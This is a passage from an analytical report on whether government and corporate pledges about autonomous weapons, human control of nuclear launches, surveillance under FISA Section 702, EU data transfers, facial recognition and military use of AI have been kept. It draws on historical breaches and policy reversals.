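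China has supported only a narrow ban on autonomous weapons. In 2018 its diplomats said that China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A 2022 Chinese working paper defined "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as those that are lethal, act without human intervention throughout their mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and teach themselves to exceed what their makers expected. A weapon must have all five features to meet this definition, so any weapon that can be stopped falls outside it. Few commanders would want a weapon they couldn't stop, so China could support such a ban without giving up much.

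Russia has said more directly that it considers existing law sufficient, opposes a new treaty and thinks each state should decide how to keep humans in control. This position offers little reassurance, but it would be hard for Russia to violate.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

President Biden and President Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was new for China, which had not joined the similar pledge that the United States, the United Kingdom and France made in 2022. A system that launched nuclear missiles without any human decision would clearly violate the agreement.

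The two leaders' statement does not cover the information on which the human relies. If a president has six minutes to respond to an AI system's report of incoming missiles, the president still makes the decision, but the report may have determined it in practice. The leaders also did not announce any way of checking each other's systems.

The United States has since rescinded an internal rule that supported its side of the pledge. Guidance issued with a Biden memorandum in October 2024 barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance". This doesn't mean that the Trump administration wants automated launches. Congress has declared that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders, and the Senate's draft defence act would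 forbid using AI for any decision to launch. But an official who wanted to weaken human control would now have one fewer internal rule to change. Trump's talks with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 produced no publicly known agreement extending the pledge to other weapons.

Both countries have strong reasons to keep this promise. No leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war by mistake, or to lose the power to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The pledge is credible mainly because neither country would want to break it, so it is weak evidence of how either would treat a limit on conventional weapons it wanted to use.

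### What happened to older promises

All these pledges are recent, and most have not yet been seriously tested. Older limits on weapons have a longer record, which includes one of the largest known violations of an arms treaty.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and became one of its three depositary states. The treaty bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspection system. Within about two years, the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization, to hide a greatly expanded weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

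In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials raised the outbreak publicly the following year, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got much firmer evidence only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for some fifteen years.

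Even this discovery brought little punishment. The British and American governments wanted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to cooperate on other matters, so they pressed him mostly in private. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia then agreed to visits by British and American experts, but the arrangement broke down within a few years without opening Russia's military laboratories. The penalty *C* depends on both how bad the breach is and what the listeners want at the time.

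The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It had prepared in secret, and it carried out dozens of tests that autumn, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. France had never joined the pause, and its tests in 1960 gave the Soviet government an excuse to resume.

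The Soviet Union withdrew its promise openly, but gave its rivals too little warning to act on. Other governments protested, and the United States resumed underground tests within two weeks. Each side therefore lost the benefit of the other's restraint, which mattered more than the protests. Two years later the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where outsiders could most easily detect them.

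The pauses in nuclear testing that the five main nuclear powers began in the 1990s have lasted much longer. None of the five had openly carried out another nuclear explosion by the end of 2025, even though the treaty banning all tests has never entered into force. Some of this restraint is easy, since the United States can study its warheads with supercomputers and laboratory experiments. Disputes now concern explosions too small to identify with confidence. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test in 2020, and China denied it.

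American policy on anti-personnel mines has changed with elections more than with evidence. President Obama announced in 2014 that the United States would not use them outside the Korean peninsula. The first Trump administration cancelled that limit in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022. In November 2024, Biden approved a transfer of such mines to Ukraine, despite his own policy against helping others use them outside Korea. Hegseth reversed the limit again in December 2025.

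Officials announced these changes, or reporters quickly learned of them. Campaigners and some allied governments objected, but no president faced noticeable consequences. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland also gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the treaty that bans these mines, citing the threat from Russia. They had meant to keep their promises when they made them, but the mines later became more valuable to them.

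**Anti-satellite weapons.** In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. More than 30 other states have made the same promise, but Russia and China have not. No state that made the promise is known to have broken it.

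A breach would be hard to hide, because several countries and private companies track debris. But the promise is narrow. It doesn't forbid a state from owning anti-satellite missiles, testing them without hitting anything, using them in a war or attacking satellites by other means. The United States had already shown in 2008 that it could shoot down a satellite, and because it depends on satellites more than any other country, it would harm itself by filling their orbits with fragments.

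In these cases, governments secretly broke their promises when they could hide a valuable programme, and tended to withdraw openly when their conduct was visible and their interests changed. The promises that lasted were easy to check or demanded little sacrifice, or both. Autonomy in a weapon is harder to see than a nuclear explosion or a cloud of debris, because a software update can turn a supervised weapon into an autonomous one. The Soviet biological programme may therefore be the closer comparison for secrecy, though the weapons have little else in common.

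### Would they have done it anyway?

A government can build a good record by promising only what it already intends to do. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this point in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They were answering scholars such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had argued that states generally keep their agreements and that breaches come more often from unclear wording or limited capacity than from deliberate cheating. On that view, threats of punishment are mostly unnecessary.

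Downs and his colleagues replied that the success rate means little unless we know what the promises required. They measured an agreement's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. A shallow agreement needs no enforcement because nobody gains much by breaking it. As agreements get deeper, states are more tempted to cheat, so the punishment has to be harsher.

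Suppose governments make 100 promises. They keep all 90 that require nothing new, but break five of the ten that require real sacrifice. Overall compliance is 95%, but a promise that requires sacrifice has only an even chance of being kept. In the small model, a speaker whose *B* is zero keeps its promise even if nobody could detect a breach.

The objection fits much of the record on autonomous weapons. Horowitz told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about the rewrite of the directive because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He may well be right, since an army that fields an unpredictable weapon endangers its own soldiers. But if so, the military would do much of the testing even without the directive, and a foreign government learns little about American restraint from that testing.

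Later researchers tried to separate the effect of a promise from the choice to make it. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein responded in 2005 that much of this apparent effect came from differences between governments that existed before any of them accepted the rule. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments with similar backgrounds and still found that the commitment restrained them. Their exchange suggests that prior differences explain some of the apparent effect of promises, but not all of it. Promises about monetary rules are more likely to hold than most, though, because investors can see a payment restriction almost at once.

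Another reply is that a promise that requires little when it is made can constrain a government later. Nuclear powers that stopped testing when they had little need for new warheads may later want to test, and the existing pause gives opponents of testing, at home and abroad, a clear standard to defend. This effect has limits, since five members left the mine treaty when the danger from Russia grew. But they had to give notice and explain themselves, so their neighbours had more warning than the Soviet Union gave before it resumed nuclear testing in 1961.

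A promise that changes no government's conduct may still show which governments are content to live with a limit, provided the promise would inconvenience the others. A state planning to use autonomous weapons could sign the Political Declaration without changing its plans, so a signature shows almost nothing about whether a state has such plans. A promise never to let a weapon choose human targets would show more, because a state that wanted such weapons would have something to lose by making it.

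No government is publicly known to have broken any of the recent pledges on autonomous weapons or nuclear control, but few of those pledges have required a government to give up a weapon it wanted. The Pentagon's directive is the most likely to be tested in this way soon. If the Pentagon's reviewers refuse or delay a weapon that the new command wants, and that decision becomes public, foreign governments will have their first good evidence that the directive restrains anyone.

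## Have government assurances about surveillance held?

Governments have made promises about surveillance for much longer than about autonomous weapons. Leaks, audits and court rulings have since revealed what many of them were doing at the time, so we can compare their words with their conduct.

### American promises about spying at home

In April 1971 Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told a meeting of newspaper editors that "we do not target on American citizens". The law that created the CIA denied it any role in internal security. But the agency was then running Operation CHAOS, which gathered information on opponents of the Vietnam War and built files on about 7,200 Americans. The New York Times exposed the CIA's domestic spying in December 1974, and the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church to investigate. The Church Committee also found that the National Security Agency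 (NSA), which intercepts communications, had received copies of international telegrams from American cable companies for three decades.

The government punished hardly anyone. Helms paid a $2,000 fine in 1977, but that was for misleading the Senate about Chile. The main consequence was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which required the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. It also made it a crime for officials to conduct such wiretaps without legal authority.

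After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries without a court order if it suspected a link to terrorism. In April 2004 he told an audience in Buffalo that "a wiretap requires a court order" and that nothing had changed. The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005, and the White House replied that he had been talking only about the Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law.

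An official who broke FISA could go to prison for five years. But the threat was weak, because the Justice Department, which would have to prosecute, had approved the programme. In 2008 Congress instead changed the law to give immunity to the phone companies that had helped and to create a new legal basis for similar surveillance, Section 702 of FISA.

The best-known false assurance came on 12 March 2013. Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper said, and when Wyden pressed him he added, "Not wittingly." The NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, including the numbers, times and durations, though not what people said. On 5 June the Guardian published a secret court order, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that required Verizon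 to hand over its records.

Wyden's staff had sent Clapper the question a day earlier and later offered him the chance to correct his answer. Clapper first called his answer the "least untruthful" one he could give, then apologized and said he had been thinking of a different programme. Prosecutors charged Snowden but not Clapper, who kept his job until January 2017.

In the small model, a speaker who doesn't want to promise can stay silent. Clapper had less freedom, because refusing to answer would have suggested that the programme existed. An official who has to protect a secret may give the same denial whether or not it is true, so listeners should give it less weight.

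The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 ended the bulk collection. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could get them only by asking about a specific person, account or device. The act also required the government to publish figures on its surveillance and more of the FISA court's important rulings. The government kept this promise, and the NSA even stopped using the replacement system in early 2019, after technical problems gave it records it had no right to. The legal authority lapsed in 2020.

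The promise was easier to keep because the programme had achieved little. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal watchdog, found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In the small model's terms, *B* was low, but it is much higher for Section 702. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that, by the government's own estimate, over three-fifths of the president's daily intelligence briefing depends on Section 702.

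### The FBI's searches under Section 702

Section 702 lets the government make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. On 6 June 2013, a day after the Verizon leak, Clapper assured the public that Section 702 "cannot be used to intentionally target any U.S. citizen". He described the law correctly, but Americans write to foreigners, so the government also collects some messages from Americans, and officials can then search the collection for a particular American.

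The word "intentionally", which also appears in OpenAI's Pentagon contract, applied to the collection but not to these searches. Separate rules required FBI employees to have a specific reason to think that a search would find foreign intelligence or, until 2024, evidence of a crime.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2025), the Justice Department's internal watchdog, describes what happened next in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices*. From about 2016, department lawyers auditing the searches found a growing number that broke the rules. In 2018 the FISA court held that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Constitution. The FBI made changes, but in 2021 the court still called the problems "substantial and persistent". FBI staff had searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects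 in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

The audits led to these findings because the Justice Department must report every violation it discovers to the court. The public learned of the findings later, when the government released the court's opinions. The court did not stop the surveillance. The inspector general's review describes changes to training, software and discipline but does not mention prosecutions.

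The table gives the published counts of FBI searches for Americans' data. Each reporting year runs from December to November.

| Reporting year | Searches | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | up to 3.4 million | Every search |
| 2022 | about 200,000 | Every search |
| 2022, recounted | 119,383 | Different search terms |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Different search terms |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Different search terms |
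| 2025 | 7,413 | Different search terms |

The last three figures come from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published in April 2026. The recount for 2022 is in an official summary, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, and the two older totals are in Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*. The change of method matters because a name that ten agents search for now counts once instead of ten times. The FBI can also overcount. If an agent runs 50 searches together and only one concerns an American, it counts all 50.

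The biggest drop followed a change to the software. Until mid-2021, FBI systems included Section 702 data in a search unless the user excluded it, and some staff searched it without knowing. The FBI changed the systems so that users had to choose to include the data. It also required staff to get a lawyer's approval for large groups of searches and to write down the reason for each search about an American. In April 2024 Congress made several of these measures law. It also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every search about an American. The Justice Department must now audit every search that the FBI has labelled as being about an American.

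The inspector general concluded that the widespread abuse of a few years earlier appeared to have stopped, and that most remaining violations were mistakes such as typing errors. But the review covered only one year and relied on Justice Department lawyers to judge which searches broke the rules. The inspector general declined to say the problem was "entirely in the past". FBI staff also worried that colleagues were now avoiding searches they should have made, so some of the decline may have led to missed threats.

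The low counts are also incomplete. According to Just Security, Justice Department lawyers discovered in August 2024 that FBI staff could use a filter to pick out people in contact with a foreign target and read their messages. The FBI had not treated this as a search, so it had probably skipped the approvals and written reasons, and nobody had counted or audited the results. The FBI disabled the filter in early 2025. ODNI called that year's increase in counted searches slight, although it was 34%. Some of the increase could have come from staff switching from the filter to searches that the FBI did count, but nobody can tell without records from the filter.

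A similar problem came up in 2026. On 17 March the FISA court approved another year of collection but objected to the tools agencies used to sort through messages, according to a New York Times report described by The American Prospect (2026). The court's opinion is secret, but the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits, says press reports describe a second FBI filter that escaped the 2024 rules, and similar tools at the NSA and CIA.

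Even a promise to release the classified surveillance opinion failed. At the end of April, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote that they expected the administration to publish it within 15 days. Senator Ron Wyden's office presented their letter as a commitment in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, but the two senators could only say what they expected the administration to do. The administration refused, as Wyden (2026) told colleagues in June. By late November the opinion was 72 days overdue and a privacy group had sued for it, according to Rijo (2026) in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*.

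Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reported that Wyden has also warned of a separate classified matter that he thinks would stun Americans. He gave a similar warning in 2011 about a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act, and the Snowden leaks proved him right. Outsiders can't check the new warning, but his record is a reason to take it seriously.

Klein (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the 2024 reforms were working and that Congress should not require the FBI to get a court order for these searches. Just Security's contributors disagree, saying that staff ignored those reforms whenever they used the filter and that judges could handle approving a few thousand searches a year. According to a Senate speech published by GovInfo, searches concerning politicians, journalists and religious groups more than tripled in 2025. The rise doesn't prove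 abuse, since each search may have had a good reason, but such searches most need an outside check.

Section 702 expired in June 2026 after members of both parties blocked a temporary extension (ABC News, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026). An expiry date gives Congress leverage over the agencies, but this surveillance can continue for nine months after the deadline because the court's March approval lasts until 17 March 2027. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the newly elected Congress took over. They hoped to do so through the annual defence bill (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026).

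### What the United States promised Europe

European law forbids companies from sending personal data to a country that doesn't protect it adequately, and the EU's highest court can annul a decision that a country's protection is adequate. The United States doesn't control that court, and many American companies depend on European data. American officials have therefore had to improve their assurances about surveillance twice.

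| Agreement | What the United States offered on surveillance | What EU courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor, 2000 | Privacy principles for companies, with a broad exception for national security | Annulled the decision in 2015 |
| Privacy Shield, 2016 | Letters from officials, and an ombudsperson in the State Department for complaints | Annulled the decision in 2020 |
| Data Privacy Framework, 2023 | A presidential order with listed purposes and limits, and a review body that can bind intelligence agencies | Upheld the decision in 2025; appeal filed |

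Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, brought the first case after the Snowden leaks. The European Court of Justice held that American protection had to be "essentially equivalent" to Europe's. Safe Harbor, the data-transfer agreement at issue, had barely dealt with surveillance. For its replacement, Privacy Shield, the office of the director of national intelligence explained the limits on American surveillance in writing, and the European Commission announced that the United States had ruled out "indiscriminate mass surveillance" of the transferred data. In 2020 the court found that American law still allowed more surveillance than was strictly necessary, and that the Privacy Shield ombudsperson was not independent enough and could not give intelligence agencies binding orders.

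President Biden answered these objections almost point by point in Executive Order 14086 of October 2022. The order listed twelve legitimate purposes for intercepting communications, banned others such as suppressing dissent, and required surveillance to be necessary and proportionate. eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* describes the Data Protection Review Court, which the government also created within the executive branch to hear Europeans' complaints. Its decisions bind the agencies.

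Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the new agreement. The EU's General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, and he appealed to the higher court on 31 October. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), he argues that the review court is not properly independent or established by law. He also objects that the agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval from an independent authority, and that the president can secretly add to the purposes for which this is allowed. No judgment on the appeal appears to have been published by early December 2026. Euronews (2025) quoted a privacy expert as saying that the higher court had struck down both earlier agreements.

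The General Court judged American law as it stood in July 2023. According to EU Law Analysis (2025), earlier rulings had looked at the situation at the time of the legal challenge. The oversight Europe was relying on has weakened since July 2023. PCLOB is meant to have five members from both parties, and the 2022 order encouraged it to review how the agencies carried out the new safeguards. In January 2025 President Trump removed its Democratic members. The Record reported that this left only one member, a Republican, so the board could not open or close projects, though its staff could continue existing work.

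A judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the removals were illegal, but in July the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, let them stand during the government's appeal. The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide whether the president could dismiss a member of the FTC (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). The president won that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. The PCLOB case was still before the appeals court in mid-November 2026, according to James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026).

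The FTC also enforces companies' promises under the agreement, so Schrems's organization, noyb, argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the ruling removes one of the agreement's foundations. Duball (2026) reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that American and European officials said in November that the agreement was safe. Both have reasons to say so, since neither wants to interrupt the trade. The Commission could itself suspend the agreement if American law changed, but a court has so far been much more willing to act.

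The European court got more specific assurances because it could withhold something valuable just by finding the text too weak, without proving that anyone had broken a promise. The same process sometimes works inside the United States. In February 2025, the FISA court refused to approve surveillance of drug traffickers until the NSA and CIA wrote a stricter standard for Americans' data into their procedures. ODNI reports that the government made the changes and got approval in April.

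But making a promise more specific doesn't ensure that it is kept. A September 2025 PCLOB review found that the intelligence agencies had updated their policies to match the 2022 order, but that doesn't show that analysts followed them. A European who complains to the review court gets the same standard answer whether or not the court finds a violation. Penalties have fallen mainly on businesses. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for continuing to send data to the United States after the 2020 judgment, while the agencies whose surveillance had caused the problem paid nothing.

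### Live facial recognition in New Orleans

New Orleans officials had already given one misleading assurance about facial recognition. They said for years that the police did not use it, but in November 2020 The Lens, a local news site, reported that officers had been using it through state and federal partners. The police department explained that it did not own the technology.

The city council banned facial recognition that December, then relaxed the ban in 2022. Under the new ordinance, police could use the technology to identify particular suspects in violent crimes, but not as a "surveillance tool" for watching people in public. They had to send images to trained examiners at a state centre and report their searches to the council.

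In May 2025 the Washington Post revealed that the police had been getting around these rules since early 2023. Project NOLA, a private nonprofit run by a former police officer, had more than 200 cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. When the software found a match, it sent an alert to officers' phones. The alerts had contributed to dozens of arrests, but the department had not included them in its reports to the council.

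The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the alerts in April while the department checked whether they were legal. After the story appeared, the department said that it did not own or manage Project NOLA's AI. It had used the same defence in 2020, and it again failed to address whether officers were using the results. No officer is publicly known to have lost a job over the breach. By June the council was considering a proposal to allow live facial recognition, so the main effect of exposing the breach might have been to make the conduct legal.

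The ordinance was specific and legally binding, and it required regular reports. But the police wrote those reports themselves, and the council did not control the organization that owned the cameras. Anyone the software wrongly flagged would have had little way of knowing why an officer had stopped them, because police reports often left out the role of facial recognition.

### Buying data about Americans

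Agencies can also buy information they would otherwise need a warrant to demand. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone location history from a phone company. Brokers sell similar data from apps and advertising, and several agencies have concluded that the ruling doesn't cover purchases. The House of Representatives voted in April 2024 to stop agencies buying such data without a court order, but the bill never became law.

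Official statements on this subject are often accurate but narrow. In March 2023 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told a Senate committee that to his knowledge the bureau did not currently buy location data derived from internet advertising, though it had in the past. Three years later his successor, Kash Patel, told the same committee that the FBI did buy commercially available information and had found it valuable. Senator Ron Wyden asked Patel to commit to not buying Americans' location data, and Patel did not make that commitment. The FBI had not broken a promise, because Wray had described only what it was doing at the time.

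The NSA's director wrote to Senator Ron Wyden in December 2023 that the agency did not buy location data from phones known to be in use in the United States. A broker's data may not show clearly where a phone is, so the agency could buy location data from phones in the country without contradicting this assurance. The director acknowledged that the agency bought some records of Americans' internet traffic. These records show which computers connected to each other but not what they sent.

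Few official statements mention analysing such data with AI, and those that do don't rule it out. In an August 2023 policy, the Department of Homeland Security said it would not use AI for "improper systemic, indiscriminate, or large-scale monitoring" of people. The policy didn't define "improper", so officials could defend a very large programme as proper. A month later, the department's inspector general reported that three of its agencies had bought phone location data without completing the required privacy assessments. In May 2024, the intelligence agencies adopted shared rules that call for extra safeguards around sensitive purchased data but don't stop them from buying it or searching it with AI.

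AI makes the gap in these statements more important. An agency that buys billions of location records gains little if it has too few analysts to study them. Software that can connect a phone to a home, a workplace and a political meeting makes the same purchase far more useful. *B* therefore rises even if the law, the data and the agency's intentions stay the same.

### What separated the promises that held

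The assurances that failed most clearly came from people describing their own secret programmes. Helms, Bush and Clapper spoke to audiences who could not check what they said, and journalists and leaks revealed the truth three months to four years later. None of the three lost office or went to prison over these statements. On this record, an official's denial that a secret programme exists is very weak evidence that it does not.

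The end of bulk phone-record collection held best. A statute required it, the records stayed with the phone companies, and the NSA had little reason to want them back. The FBI also complied better with its search rules, even though it valued the data. Training and written standards had not been enough by themselves. Violations fell after the FBI changed its software's default settings and required staff to get approval, while outside lawyers audited the results and a court examined them every year.

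New Orleans also had a binding rule, but no independent auditor. In Europe, a powerful court reviewed the safeguards, but mostly on paper. The FBI's overseers were independent and checked what the bureau did in practice, yet even they missed the filter until 2024.

The comparison is biased because people hear about surveillance promises mainly when they are broken, and agencies may have kept many others without anyone noticing. The known cases show how such promises have failed, but not how often governments keep them.

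Government assurances about surveillance have often failed because of how a term was defined. The CIA director's assurance depended on the word "target", the police's depended on "own", and the FBI decided that choosing a name from a filter was not a "query". FISA defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve communications. An analyst could ask an AI system to read a whole collection of communications and describe anyone who seems suspicious, without typing a name. Unless Congress or the FISA court makes clear that such a request is a query, an agency could search for Americans this way and still report that it had made no searches.

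## Have companies kept their promises about military and police use?

Companies have usually dropped or narrowed their promises about military and police customers publicly, often without warning. The table lists the best-known cases. "Kept" means only that no breach is publicly known.

| Promise | What happened | Result | Visible cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2018: no AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Google deleted it in February 2025 | Openly withdrawn | Criticism |
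| Axon, June 2019: no face matching on body cameras "at this time" | Axon began a police trial in December 2025 | Openly withdrawn | Criticism |
| Axon: to consult its ethics board | Axon bypassed the board in June 2022 | Openly broken | Nine resignations and a halted project |
| IBM, June 2020: no "general purpose" facial recognition | IBM won British police and immigration contracts | Disputed | Criticism |
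| Amazon, June 2020: one-year pause in police use of its facial recognition | Amazon narrowed the pause within weeks and extended it in 2021 | Reworded, then kept as of early 2024 | Lost police sales |
| Microsoft, June 2020: no facial recognition for US police until a national law | The ban was still company policy in 2023 | Kept | Little, since it had no such sales |
| OpenAI, before 2024: no "military and warfare" use | OpenAI deleted the phrase in January 2024 | Reworded without announcement | Criticism |
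| Meta, 2023: no military use of its Llama models | Meta exempted US defence users in November 2024 | Openly reworded | Criticism |
| Microsoft: no mass surveillance of civilians with its technology | Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit in September 2025 | Secretly breached by a customer, then enforced | Staff protests and some lost business |

Nobody has publicly proved that any of these companies secretly broke its promise, but Everalbum's false statements about facial recognition show that companies sometimes mislead people.

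### Google after Project Maven

Google supplied some of the technology for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and some resigned the following month, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract and published its AI principles days later, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

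In those principles, Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not "design or deploy". One was weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people. Another was surveillance technology, but only if it violated "internationally accepted norms". The principles might have allowed software that finds vehicles in drone footage, because its makers could say its main purpose was to analyse images. Google also said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, healthcare and rescue.

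The pledge seemed to affect what Google sold. In October 2018 the company dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. Google also said it lacked government certifications for parts of the job, so it's unclear how much it gave up by choice.

Later contracts came closer to the pledge's limits. In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to supply the Israeli government with cloud services. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that Google employees had worked to give Israel's military more access to AI tools after the war in Gaza began. This did not clearly violate the pledge, because under its principles Google would judge general-purpose tools differently from those built for a particular customer.

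Google deleted all four exclusions on 4 February 2025. They had still been on its website on 30 January (Tiku and De Vynck, *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and efforts to align with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" (The Star, *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons*, 2025), but a weapon could meet both standards.

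There is little evidence that Google was penalized. Shares in its parent company fell by about 7% the next day, but the company had also just reported disappointing cloud revenue and plans to spend $75 billion, mostly on AI infrastructure. Staff pressure had also weakened. Google dismissed about 50 workers after protests over Project Nimbus in April 2024. In May 2024, a letter against military contracts circulated at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and drew about 200 signatures, compared with thousands for the Maven petition.

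### OpenAI and Meta

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". Under the new version, users still could not harm people or "develop or use weapons", but the policy no longer mentioned the military, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). OpenAI said it rewrote the page to make it clearer and more readable, and did not announce the deletion.

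After the story appeared, OpenAI gave a more specific reason. It was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and told reporters that the old wording didn't make clear whether such projects were allowed, Verdict reported. That would justify an exception for defensive security work, but OpenAI removed the whole category of prohibited uses. Under the new wording, an officer could use ChatGPT to schedule fuel deliveries for an air campaign and argue that this was neither developing nor using a weapon.

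OpenAI's old ban on military use may not have restrained anyone much. In 2023 the company would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban. The Intercept also found custom versions of ChatGPT that suggested US military personnel were already using it for paperwork. OpenAI has since moved much further into defence, announcing a partnership with Anduril on defences against drones in December 2024 and winning a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025.

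Meta's licence for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, also banned military use. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American defence and security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, and it later added allied governments. Days before Meta announced the first exception, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an older Llama model. Meta said the researchers had no permission, but people run Llama on their own computers, so Meta had no practical way to notice or stop them. The ban had mostly restrained users who respected the licence, which supports Meta's case for the exception but also means the original promise gave little protection.

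### Facial recognition after George Floyd

Three companies made promises about facial recognition within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). Congress has not passed such a law. In 2023, Microsoft's policy still banned state and local police from using its face service, according to *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* (Wilding).

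Microsoft had little to give up, since it was not supplying police with the software when it made the promise, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Microsoft won't sell face recognition software to police* (2020). However, Smith said in 2019 that the company had refused to supply a Californian law enforcement agency. The policy covers only "state or local police", which leaves out federal agencies and foreign police. In June 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union published emails showing that Microsoft had earlier tried to sell facial recognition to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration.

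Amazon promised a one-year pause in "police use" of Rekognition, its image-analysis service. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* traced how the company then narrowed the pause. Archived copies of Amazon's terms show that by 26 June, sixteen days after the announcement, the pause covered only face comparison in criminal investigations. Amazon extended the pause indefinitely in May 2021.

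The distinction mattered in January 2024, when FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition. The Justice Department's description mentioned finding nudity, weapons and explosives in images, but not faces. Amazon said nothing in the description suggested a violation and denied that it had relaxed the pause. Neither Amazon nor the FBI would say whether the bureau had access to the face-comparison feature, so outsiders couldn't check Amazon's account.

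IBM told Congress that it would stop offering "general purpose" facial recognition and that it opposed using any such technology for mass surveillance. Two months later it had a £7 million contract to help build a British police database that could search for matching faces, according to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*. In 2023 it signed another contract, worth £54.7 million, for a system that would match fingerprints, and later faces, for immigration officials and police.

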